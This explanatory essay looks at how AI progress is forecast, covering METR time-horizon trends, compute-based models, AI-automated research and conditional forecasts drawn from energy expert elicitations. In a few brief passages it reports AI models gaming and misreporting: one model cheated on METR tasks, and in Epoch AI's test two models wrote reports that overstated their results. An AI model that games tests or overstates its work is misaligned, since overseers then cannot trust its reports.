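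The choice of trend changes the forecast by more than a year. The long-run doubling time was still 196 days on the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes about 5.6 doublings. Models would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 at the recent pace and in late 2029 at the long-run pace. A forecaster can't determine from the chart alone which pace will continue.

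The horizon estimates are uncertain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier set take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than that. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of these figures. The November update added much longer tasks, but people have not completed all of them, so some of the human times are estimates.

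Errors in the human times matter less for dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that these errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the recent pace, a factor of 2.3 is worth about four months. Unequal steps are a harder problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Forecasts that treat every doubling as the same amount of progress rely on an assumption that failed in at least one part of the range.

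Horizons on test tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both series grew at the recent pace, a 33-fold gap would delay milestones forecast from the chart by about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

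### Replacing the calendar with compute

Extrapolating by date assumes that whatever drove the trend will go on growing as before. Whitfill and colleagues tried to replace the date with compute, using two equations:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier, so AC is effective compute. In the first equation, the horizon is an unspecified function of effective compute. The second is Jones's equation for research, with experiment compute, E, in place of the number of researchers.

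Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon's growth rate is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, which Whitfill and colleagues expect to take only months at present rates. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, so both grow at the same rate g. This gives

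$$g_Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

Calendar time no longer appears in this formula. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and if compute stops growing, the horizon eventually stops too. This result depends on γ being constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is because horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, which, given a fixed λ/β, could not have happened if γ had been changing.

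They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β at OpenAI to be about 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues measured. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes almost 14 months to double.

Two series that both grow steadily can't show that one causes the other, as Sahal pointed out about experience curves. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within groups, and for 95% after a correction for Meta's training of small and large Llama models on the same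 amount of text.

The fit is decent, but the data are limited. They come from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues mostly inferred the horizons from other tests instead of measuring them. The trend also bends down slightly among the largest models. When they allowed for this bend, a compute slowdown delayed the arrival of one-week tasks by seven years relative to the simple trend, compared with two years under a straight line.

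In the forecast, the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 spending projection delays the date when AI can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay relative to the trend is seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings after the slowdown begins, and those happen at the slower rate.

All of this assumes that neither human nor artificial labour is the bottleneck. For human staff, the assumption hardly matters. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff to their model, give them two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, and let their number grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

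The horizon has recently been doubling every 3.6 months, faster than the forecast assumed. If that continues, models will complete month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, six years before the slowdown date and about two years before the trend date. For compute alone to explain that pace under the formula, compute would have to grow about fifteenfold a year instead of fourfold.

### Spending and supply in late 2026

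Compute is growing much more slowly than that. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2026. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion, so spending would rise by a factor of up to about 1.8. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, the four companies would add up to about 2.5 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2025.

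This is slower than the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010. Companies can make their largest training runs grow faster than total spending for a while by running them for longer or taking chips from other uses, but they can't do so indefinitely. The total includes plenty of spending unrelated to AI research, and OpenAI isn't one of the four companies, so the figures can't show whether it has kept to its own projection.

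Money is getting tighter but has not run out. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) counts future commitments by the same four companies and Oracle, and reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Physical supply looks like the firmer limit. In November, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. It listed slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as constraints. Five years of fourfold annual growth would multiply computing by about a thousand. Doing that with only twice the electricity would require chips to become about 500 times as efficient. They will not improve that much in five years, so the biggest projects would have to take an ever larger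 share of the electricity.

Compute growth therefore still looks likely to slow by about 2028, as in OpenAI's 2025 projection. But the time horizon has started growing faster, so something other than total compute must have changed.

One possible explanation for the faster growth in horizons is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for correct solutions. Companies began scaling it up rapidly in 2024, from a small base, around when horizons started to grow faster. Once it takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. In December 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought this explanation very plausible and expected the trend to slow again. The other possible explanation is that AI systems have started to do a good part of the research.

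### When AI supplies the research

In 2023 Davidson modeled how AI could speed up AI research. He took the requirement for AGI from Cotra's biological anchors, but he split research and the rest of the economy into many tasks and assumed that AI would learn the easier ones first. His main new input was the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do them all. As AI crosses that gap, it takes over more research tasks, and the extra research improves algorithms, which raises effective compute further.

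Suppose every research project needs the same tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does its share quickly and cheaply. If AI can do half the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half and complete twice as many projects. At 90% they complete ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times as many. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Under this model, AI could do most of the work for a long time without much visible effect on progress.

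Whether such a loop speeds up by itself depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A because better algorithms let the same computers run more copies. Replacing L with A in Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}A^{\lambda},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

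If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even with a fixed stock of computers. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down until someone adds more computers. For software, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which implies a slowdown, while the GATE model uses 1.25, which implies acceleration. If experiments have a third of the weight in research and can't grow, the ratio has to exceed 1.5 for progress to accelerate, and both estimates are below that. But this calculation is biased towards a slowdown, because it counts only the number of AI researchers, and better algorithms also make each one more capable.

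The AI Futures Model is the most detailed successor to Davidson's. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released it in December 2025. It models coding, which determines how fast a company can carry out an experiment, separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, a system that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make the human researchers unnecessary as well. The model then projects how quickly AI improves itself.

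The group's headline measure is how much AI speeds up software research. In the median simulation of December 2025, if research taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of that speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling was shorter than the last. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take almost four years at 20% longer each time, but less than a year and a half if each took 30% less time than the last, as in the group's earlier model.

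With one set of parameters, the new model put full automation of coding about five years later than the older model behind *AI 2027*. About two of those years came from giving early automation a smaller effect, one from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and one from counting experimental compute, which the older model left out. About one more came from revised estimates of parameters such as how quickly coding skills would improve. Most of the revision therefore concerned research inputs and how much progress they produce, and very little came from new evidence about AI.

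The older model also wrongly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the rate of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, a one-off doubling of research input speeds up progress temporarily and then leaves a permanent lead, which is about seven months if λ/β is 0.95 and efficiency triples every year. Progress stays at twice the old speed only if the help from AI keeps increasing.

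When a calendar forecast moves, it helps to know which part of the estimate changed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. Suppose the 80% horizon had been one hour at the time. On a simple exponential trend, the shorter doubling time would bring the date forward by about 19 months and the lower requirement by only 6.

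The requirement remains the weakest part. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and they assume that its excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. An increase in uplift from 1.5 to 10 would then take just over four doublings. Uplift bears directly on research, though the figures often come from programmers' own impressions.

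### What a progress multiplier measures

The *AI 2027* forecasts used an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which compares the pace of algorithmic progress with AI help to the pace human researchers would manage alone. With a multiplier of 2, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in two months without AI help. Doubling each employee's output usually produces a multiplier below 2, while doubling the pace at which overall capabilities improve usually requires one above 2.

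In November 2026 METR published an estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and guessed its share at about 80%. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Applying the same exponent to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

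A 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in labour. Suppose physical compute had been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. Algorithmic efficiency would then have to grow 2.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If labour has two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, the company needs about 4 times as much labour when λ is 1, and about 17 times as much when λ is 0.5.

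Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a multiplier of 1.7 by November. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The whole group now expects one during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, though they want companies and governments to slow it.

One way to update the forecast on a measured multiplier of 1.7 is to keep only the simulations that match it, which gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a multiplier of 1.2 in May makes the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that match 1.7 alone. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But the model gave the present such a low probability that its structure may be wrong, and selecting the few runs that match doesn't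 fix that.

The measurement is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Data from publicly available models alone could fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

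A 1.7-fold multiplier is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. AI may have become useful for research before it became as capable as the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

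### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Even if AI provides almost unlimited research labour, progress may still depend on how many experiments a company can afford. Whitfill and colleagues' main model makes the extreme assumption that only compute matters, but a version in their appendix lets labour and compute partly substitute for each other. In that version, the horizon would double in under 6 months if research labour grew tenfold and compute fourfold each year, compared with almost 9 months with human staffing. Halving the growth of compute would lengthen the doubling time with AI labour to about 8 months, so the AI labour would more than offset the slowdown.

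Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research output is

$$R=\left(\tfrac12E^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where E is experimental compute and L is labour. (When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of E times L.) The table shows how many times faster research goes if a company increases labour and keeps its computers the same.

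| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits the pace of research no matter how many AI researchers there are. Studies of capital and labour in ordinary industries usually find values below 1, which would suggest that computing power will limit an intelligence explosion.

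In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research, using data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got 2.58 when they measured experimental compute directly. When they measured it by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the largest current models, the estimate fell to about zero. The same companies and years thus gave both the first and last rows of the table. The estimates differ because the second measure assumes that useful experiments have to be as large as the models they are meant to improve. If so, bigger computers have not allowed more experiments, because the models have grown as well.

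Some experiments surely have to be large. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from switching to the transformer grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it. Someone who expects compute to be the bottleneck could add that more thinking can't shorten a three-month training run.

Davidson countered in 2025 that estimates from factories may not apply to a laboratory that suddenly has millions of able researchers, because they describe what happens when a firm adds somewhat more labour of the usual kind. Such researchers could choose better experiments, find errors before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and get more out of small models. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more experiments. These are good reasons to expect a higher ceiling, but they don't show that there is no ceiling.

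METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A speed-up of 1.7 is also too small to settle this question, since in every row of the table except the last, ten times the labour allows at least that much.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

The models of automation depend on which parts of research AI can do, and in 2026 several groups tested this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the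 human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault came with a way to measure it, and small models take little compute to test, so an agent could try many methods and keep whatever worked.

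A measurable goal isn't enough, though, because Epoch AI's task had one too. The task also required a new idea, and each attempt cost more. METR's November tests are consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

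These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks in a project and people do the rest, the researchers can get through four times as many projects. If λ is 1, that is about the increase in labour needed for a multiplier of 1.7 in the earlier calculation. A company can reach that increase with models that have poor taste, as long as people choose the questions and check the answers. Going much further would require AI to take over some of the choosing and checking. Overstated reports like the ones Epoch AI received would slow the checking.

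These tests all used only a few problems, and hardly anyone would have thought them worth running two years ago. They are better evidence of what limited AI research in mid-2026 than of what will limit it at the end of 2027.

### Researcher-years done by copies

Researcher-years are much harder to count when models do the work. Suppose a company runs 2,000 copies of a model for an hour, and each does what a person would do in that time. This is nominally one researcher-year, and the copies could finish a year's backlog of small jobs in that hour. But if none of them can manage a task longer than an hour, they can't complete a project in which each step depends on the result of the last. METR similarly does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

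Copies may also duplicate each other's work more than people do. Human researchers have different training and hunches, whereas copies of one model, given the same question, will tend to try the same things first. That would make λ lower than it is for people. But copies can read everything the others have written, and a new copy doesn't need months of training, so the delay behind Brooks's law mostly disappears. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI researchers.

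Making researchers faster speeds up research more than increasing their number by the same factor, because faster work doesn't cause extra duplication. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would do research ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers who each think and act ten times as fast would do it about 32 times as fast. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but experiments don't speed up with them, so a laboratory whose researchers mostly wait for training runs would gain much less.

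One could instead measure AI's contribution by how many extra people would have produced the same progress, which avoids counting copies. For a company with 500 researchers where AI has sped up overall progress 1.7-fold, the earlier calculation puts that contribution over a year at about 1,600 researcher-years if λ is 1 and about 8,000 if λ is 0.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on λ, which economists have not estimated precisely even for humans.

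## Whether forecasts should be stated in effort or in years

Dates are easy to check, while research effort is hard to count and sometimes secret, so a forecaster needs a good reason to state a forecast in effort. One reason is that a date such as "2050" depends on both how much effort the technology requires and how much effort will go into it each year, and nobody can recover those two estimates from the date alone.

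Expert panels still mostly report dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on its panel gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To count as AGI, an AI system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

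A forecast of AGI in 2050 doesn't show what the expert believes about compute. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would pass even Cotra's figure for all of evolution, 10^41 FLOP, before 2040. The expert may think that growth will soon slow or that AGI needs something other than compute, or may never have thought about compute. New money or electricity would bring the date forward if slow growth is the reason, but would change little if AGI needs something else. A government deciding whether to subsidise or restrict data centres would therefore want to know the reason behind the date.

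Changes in forecast dates are just as hard to interpret. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named forecasters, and only one of them moved his date closer during 2025. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. The dates don't show whether these people had changed their minds about AGI or about how fast companies would spend. Lifland and colleagues are an exception because they publish enough of their model for readers to tell.

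### Asking people what they know

Beliefs about technology and beliefs about budgets also come from different evidence. A solar researcher may know what limits the efficiency of a cell without knowing what governments will spend on solar power in 2030. In *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues review expert elicitations on energy, in which researchers put structured questions to experts and record their answers as probabilities. In 21 of these studies, the researchers told the experts what public research budget to assume. In five they did not, so each expert had to imagine the possible budgets and average over them.

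Specialists seem to do better when the question is close to their own work. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be customised, rather than what the technology would cost. They then projected costs from the rates at which costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. These costs were already known, so the experts' ratings may have benefited from hindsight.

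Splitting a forecast in this way only helps if people can define the inputs. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) suggested counting effort in "quality-adjusted research years". Using that unit requires deciding how many ordinary years a year of brilliant research is worth and, now, how much an hour of an AI model's work is worth.

Grace and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked about halving each of five inputs to AI progress. Funding pays for two of the other inputs, researcher effort and work on datasets, and researchers produce a fourth, better algorithms, so it isn't clear what respondents should have held constant. Suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues thought these people might have misunderstood the question. The answers are weak evidence, but they don't fit the common view that cheap computing drives nearly all AI progress.

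In a survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of participants thought unlimited computing would at least double the rate of progress in AI research. Participants also gave a chance of more than 75% that the largest training runs, then growing at least eightfold a year, would keep growing that fast for ten years. Growth has since slowed to four- or fivefold. We can therefore already score the forecast about training runs, but we will never be able to test the one about unlimited computing, because nobody will ever have it.

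### Finding where forecasters disagree

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast three inputs that outsiders can measure: the lowest price of computing power, spending on the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training on an image-recognition test. Hadshar and the institute ran these forecasts through Cotra's model. With the superforecasters' medians, the model gave a 35% chance that developers could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100. With Cotra's own inputs, it had given about 46% by 2050. Both runs used the same compute requirement, so the difference came entirely from the forecasts of price, spending and efficiency.

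The rate of algorithmic progress was one large source of disagreement. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, compares the superforecasters' range, equivalent to a 1.2- to 1.6-fold improvement a year, with Epoch AI's default range of 1.6- to 4.5-fold. Most later estimates are closer to Epoch AI's, but the superforecasters were asked about image recognition, so their answer could be right and still mislead anyone who applies it to language models.

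Forecasts of inputs can also reveal a mistake early. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of computing prices and spending indicated that some of the tournament's forecasts for the end of 2024 were already wrong. A forecaster who had only said "2070" would have learned nothing about that forecast's accuracy by then. But other input forecasts in the comparison run to 2100, and nobody can fully score those any sooner than a forecast of a date.

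### Energy forecasts under stated budgets

Energy researchers have the most practice with conditional forecasts, because governments pay for much of the research and want to know what more funding would achieve. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Anadon, 2016) used answers collected from 100 experts on 25 technologies between 2009 and 2011. Each expert recommended a research budget for the US government, then estimated what the technology would cost in 2030 under business as usual and with half the recommended budget, the full amount and ten times the amount. For each case, they gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile.

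Chan and Anadon picked one representative expert for each of six fields and put that person's answers into a model of the American energy system. The recommended budgets raised the economic surplus in 2030 by $29 billion compared with business as usual, and the returns could justify a tenfold increase over 2012 spending. *Energy technology expert elicitations for policy* (2014) reports that asking experts about budgets up to ten times the recommended level still didn't cover a wide enough range. The researchers couldn't find the best budget because benefits were still rising 10% faster than costs at $15 billion a year, the most the study considered.

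People who work on a technology have a reason to say that money would help it. The 2014 paper tested for this bias by comparing how well experts said they knew each sub-field with how much of the budget they gave it, and found little sign of favouritism. But the test can't detect a bias that a whole field shares, and in every field most experts recommended spending more than the government was.

The experts expected only modest savings from more research money. Verdolini and colleagues report that going from a low to a high research budget lowered median cost estimates by roughly 4% for solar power, 2% for bioenergy and 1% for nuclear power and biofuels. The experts' ranges under any single budget were far wider than these differences. The averages also combine very different budgets, since a "high" budget for solar power meant $342 million in one study and $4.1 billion in another.

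More research did not reliably make the experts more certain either. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (2015) found that estimates for solar power became more uncertain under larger budgets, because the extra money improved the good outcomes more than the bad ones. In the 2014 paper, American experts gave relatively narrower ranges under larger budgets, while European experts gave wider ones. This may be because only the Americans had designed the research programmes they were judging.

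Public research may also be the wrong input to specify. Governments control it more directly than other inputs, but it can be a small part of the effort. *Water electrolysis* reports estimates from ten experts on electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. They expected more research funding to lower costs by 7 to 24% by 2030, and larger-scale production to lower them by a further 22 to 29%.

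### What solar experts got wrong

Solar power shows what a forecaster loses by leaving out the inputs. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008) asked 18 experts how likely solar modules were to reach two prices. The first, $0.30 per watt, was roughly what solar power needed to compete in bulk electricity. The researchers added the second, $1.20, after the first respondents called $0.30 "way too low". Everyone gave at least a 70% chance of $1.20 by 2030, but only 7 of the 18 thought $0.30 was more likely than not. Modules were selling for less than $0.30 by about 2020.

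These forecasts were by date and stated no input path, so we have to reconstruct what went wrong. Worldwide solar capacity grew about eightyfold between 2007 and 2020. At a learning rate of 23%, that would have lowered the 2007 bulk price of about $3.50 to $0.67. A forecaster who predicted this growth exactly and applied the experience curve would still have been too pessimistic, though less so than one who expected slow growth. Part of the remaining gap may come from the starting price, which a silicon shortage had probably inflated.

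Curtright and colleagues also asked 14 of the experts about the effects of specific policies, including a tenfold increase in research and a tenfold increase in deployment. Most thought research would do more to raise efficiency, while deployment would do more to lower prices. The later boom is consistent with that answer, although the effects of production and time are as hard to separate here as elsewhere. A reader interested in policy would have learned more from that answer than from the pessimistic dates.

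Experts can still be overconfident when they are asked about budgets. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks expert forecasts against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. It does the same for forecasts made from earlier data with two models, the experience curve and the time trend. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, reports in its account of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. The median forecasts were too high in five of the six cases.

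Models based on production and models based on time both beat the experts, so the comparison doesn't favour effort over years. It covers at most ten years and a few related technologies that benefited from some of the same policies. But other evidence also suggests that experts are too pessimistic. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts questioned in 2020 expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half of what an earlier group had predicted in 2015. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, suggest that experts may dwell on obstacles, and that people are bad at imagining how small improvements add up. For a product with a long cost record, a forecaster should probably start from the record and ask experts mainly about what might break the trend. Without a record, the forecaster has little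 choice but to rely on experts.

### One forecast in both forms

Suppose a forecaster is asked at the start of 2027 when a new kind of power plant will first supply electricity for a full year. She thinks the plant has a 10% chance of working by the time the world has spent $5 billion more on it, 30% by $10 billion, 60% by $20 billion, 80% by $40 billion and 85% by $80 billion. This is her distribution over the requirement, and the remaining 15% is the chance that the plant needs more than $80 billion or never works. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that spending will be $1 billion a year, a 30% chance that it will be $2 billion and a 20% chance that it will be $4 billion, all adjusted for inflation. For simplicity, she assumes that spending faster wastes nothing and that budgets don't depend on results.

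At $2 billion a year, the world will have spent $20 billion by the end of 2036, so the chance of a working plant by then is 60%. The table gives the same calculation for each budget. The last row weights the three budgets by their probabilities.

| Yearly spending | Chance of this budget | Plant by end of 2031 | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| $2 billion | 30% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
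| $4 billion | 20% | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Any of these | | 26% | 49% | 71% |

If she had published only dates, readers would have seen only the last row. If governments later fix spending at $1 billion a year, the last row will be out of date, but the first row will still hold, and readers can look up the new odds without asking her. This works as long as readers learn nothing new about the technology from the decision. It might also fail after a deep cut, because teams break up and later researchers have to relearn what they knew. Few of the energy studies covered deep cuts, so there is little evidence on how much effort such a cut wastes.

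Suppose a second forecaster also gives 49% by 2036, but for different reasons. He is almost sure that spending will stay at $1 billion a year (90%, with 5% for each of the other two budgets). He also thinks the plant is easier to build, with a 46% chance by $10 billion, 65% by $20 billion and 80% by $40 billion. At the end of 2036 the world has spent $10 billion and has no plant. We can score both forecasters with the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). For the budgets, we add the squares for all three possibilities. Lower scores are better.

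| | Plant by 2036 | Plant by $10 billion | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Second forecaster | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The two forecasters are equally good if we score only the dates they predicted. If we score their technology and budget forecasts separately, the first did better on the technology and the second on the budget. One case proves little, but after twenty such cases we would know which forecaster to ask about the technology and which to ask about the budget.

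### Conditions that never come true

If governments cancel the programme in 2029 after $3 billion, nobody can score the first forecaster's requirement, whatever it was, because her first figure was for $5 billion. Her budget forecast still counts, since she gave cancellation no chance. A forecaster should therefore always publish the probability of the condition with the conditional forecast, so that readers can see whether she chose a condition she never expected to be met. She can also add smaller, earlier tests, as ERDA did with the reviews in its fusion plan.

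Conditional forecasts can also mislead the people who set budgets, because funders tend to spend more after good results. If spending reaches $4 billion a year, that may be because early tests went well, so a working plant is more likely than if a government had simply decided to spend that much. The same reverse causality inflates some experience curves. A tournament question such as "if spending exceeds $4 billion, will there be a plant?" can therefore lead readers to overestimate what the spending would achieve. The energy studies mostly avoid this problem by having experts imagine that the government has set the budget.

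Secrecy makes forecasts stated in effort harder to check for AI than for power plants. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that someone who forecasts a capability at a thousand times today's effective compute could claim, after almost any outcome, that effective compute had or hadn't reached that level. To prevent this, a forecaster can name in advance whose estimate will count, or use a cruder measure that outsiders can see, such as the industry's total spending. The forecast would then be less accurate about the technology, but others could check it.

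Some steps take the same time no matter how much anyone spends. If the plant needs $10 billion of research followed by six years of licensing and construction, it takes 16 years at $1 billion a year and 8.5 years at $4 billion, so quadrupling annual spending saves less than half the time. "$10 billion and then six years" describes this better than either "$10 billion" or "16 years" alone.

### When a date is enough

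Most people plan by dates. A school revising its curriculum or a worker choosing a career can't affect how much research companies do and mainly needs the odds for each year. The last row of the table is enough for them, although whoever calculates it still has to consider the rows above.

A date is also enough when inputs have grown steadily and will probably continue to, since effort and time then give nearly the same forecast. The same is true of most forecasts about the next few months, because companies have already hired the staff and bought the computers. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model would be by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours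 and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos. That result alone suggested the forecasts were too low, and a separate forecast of research inputs would hardly have made this clearer.

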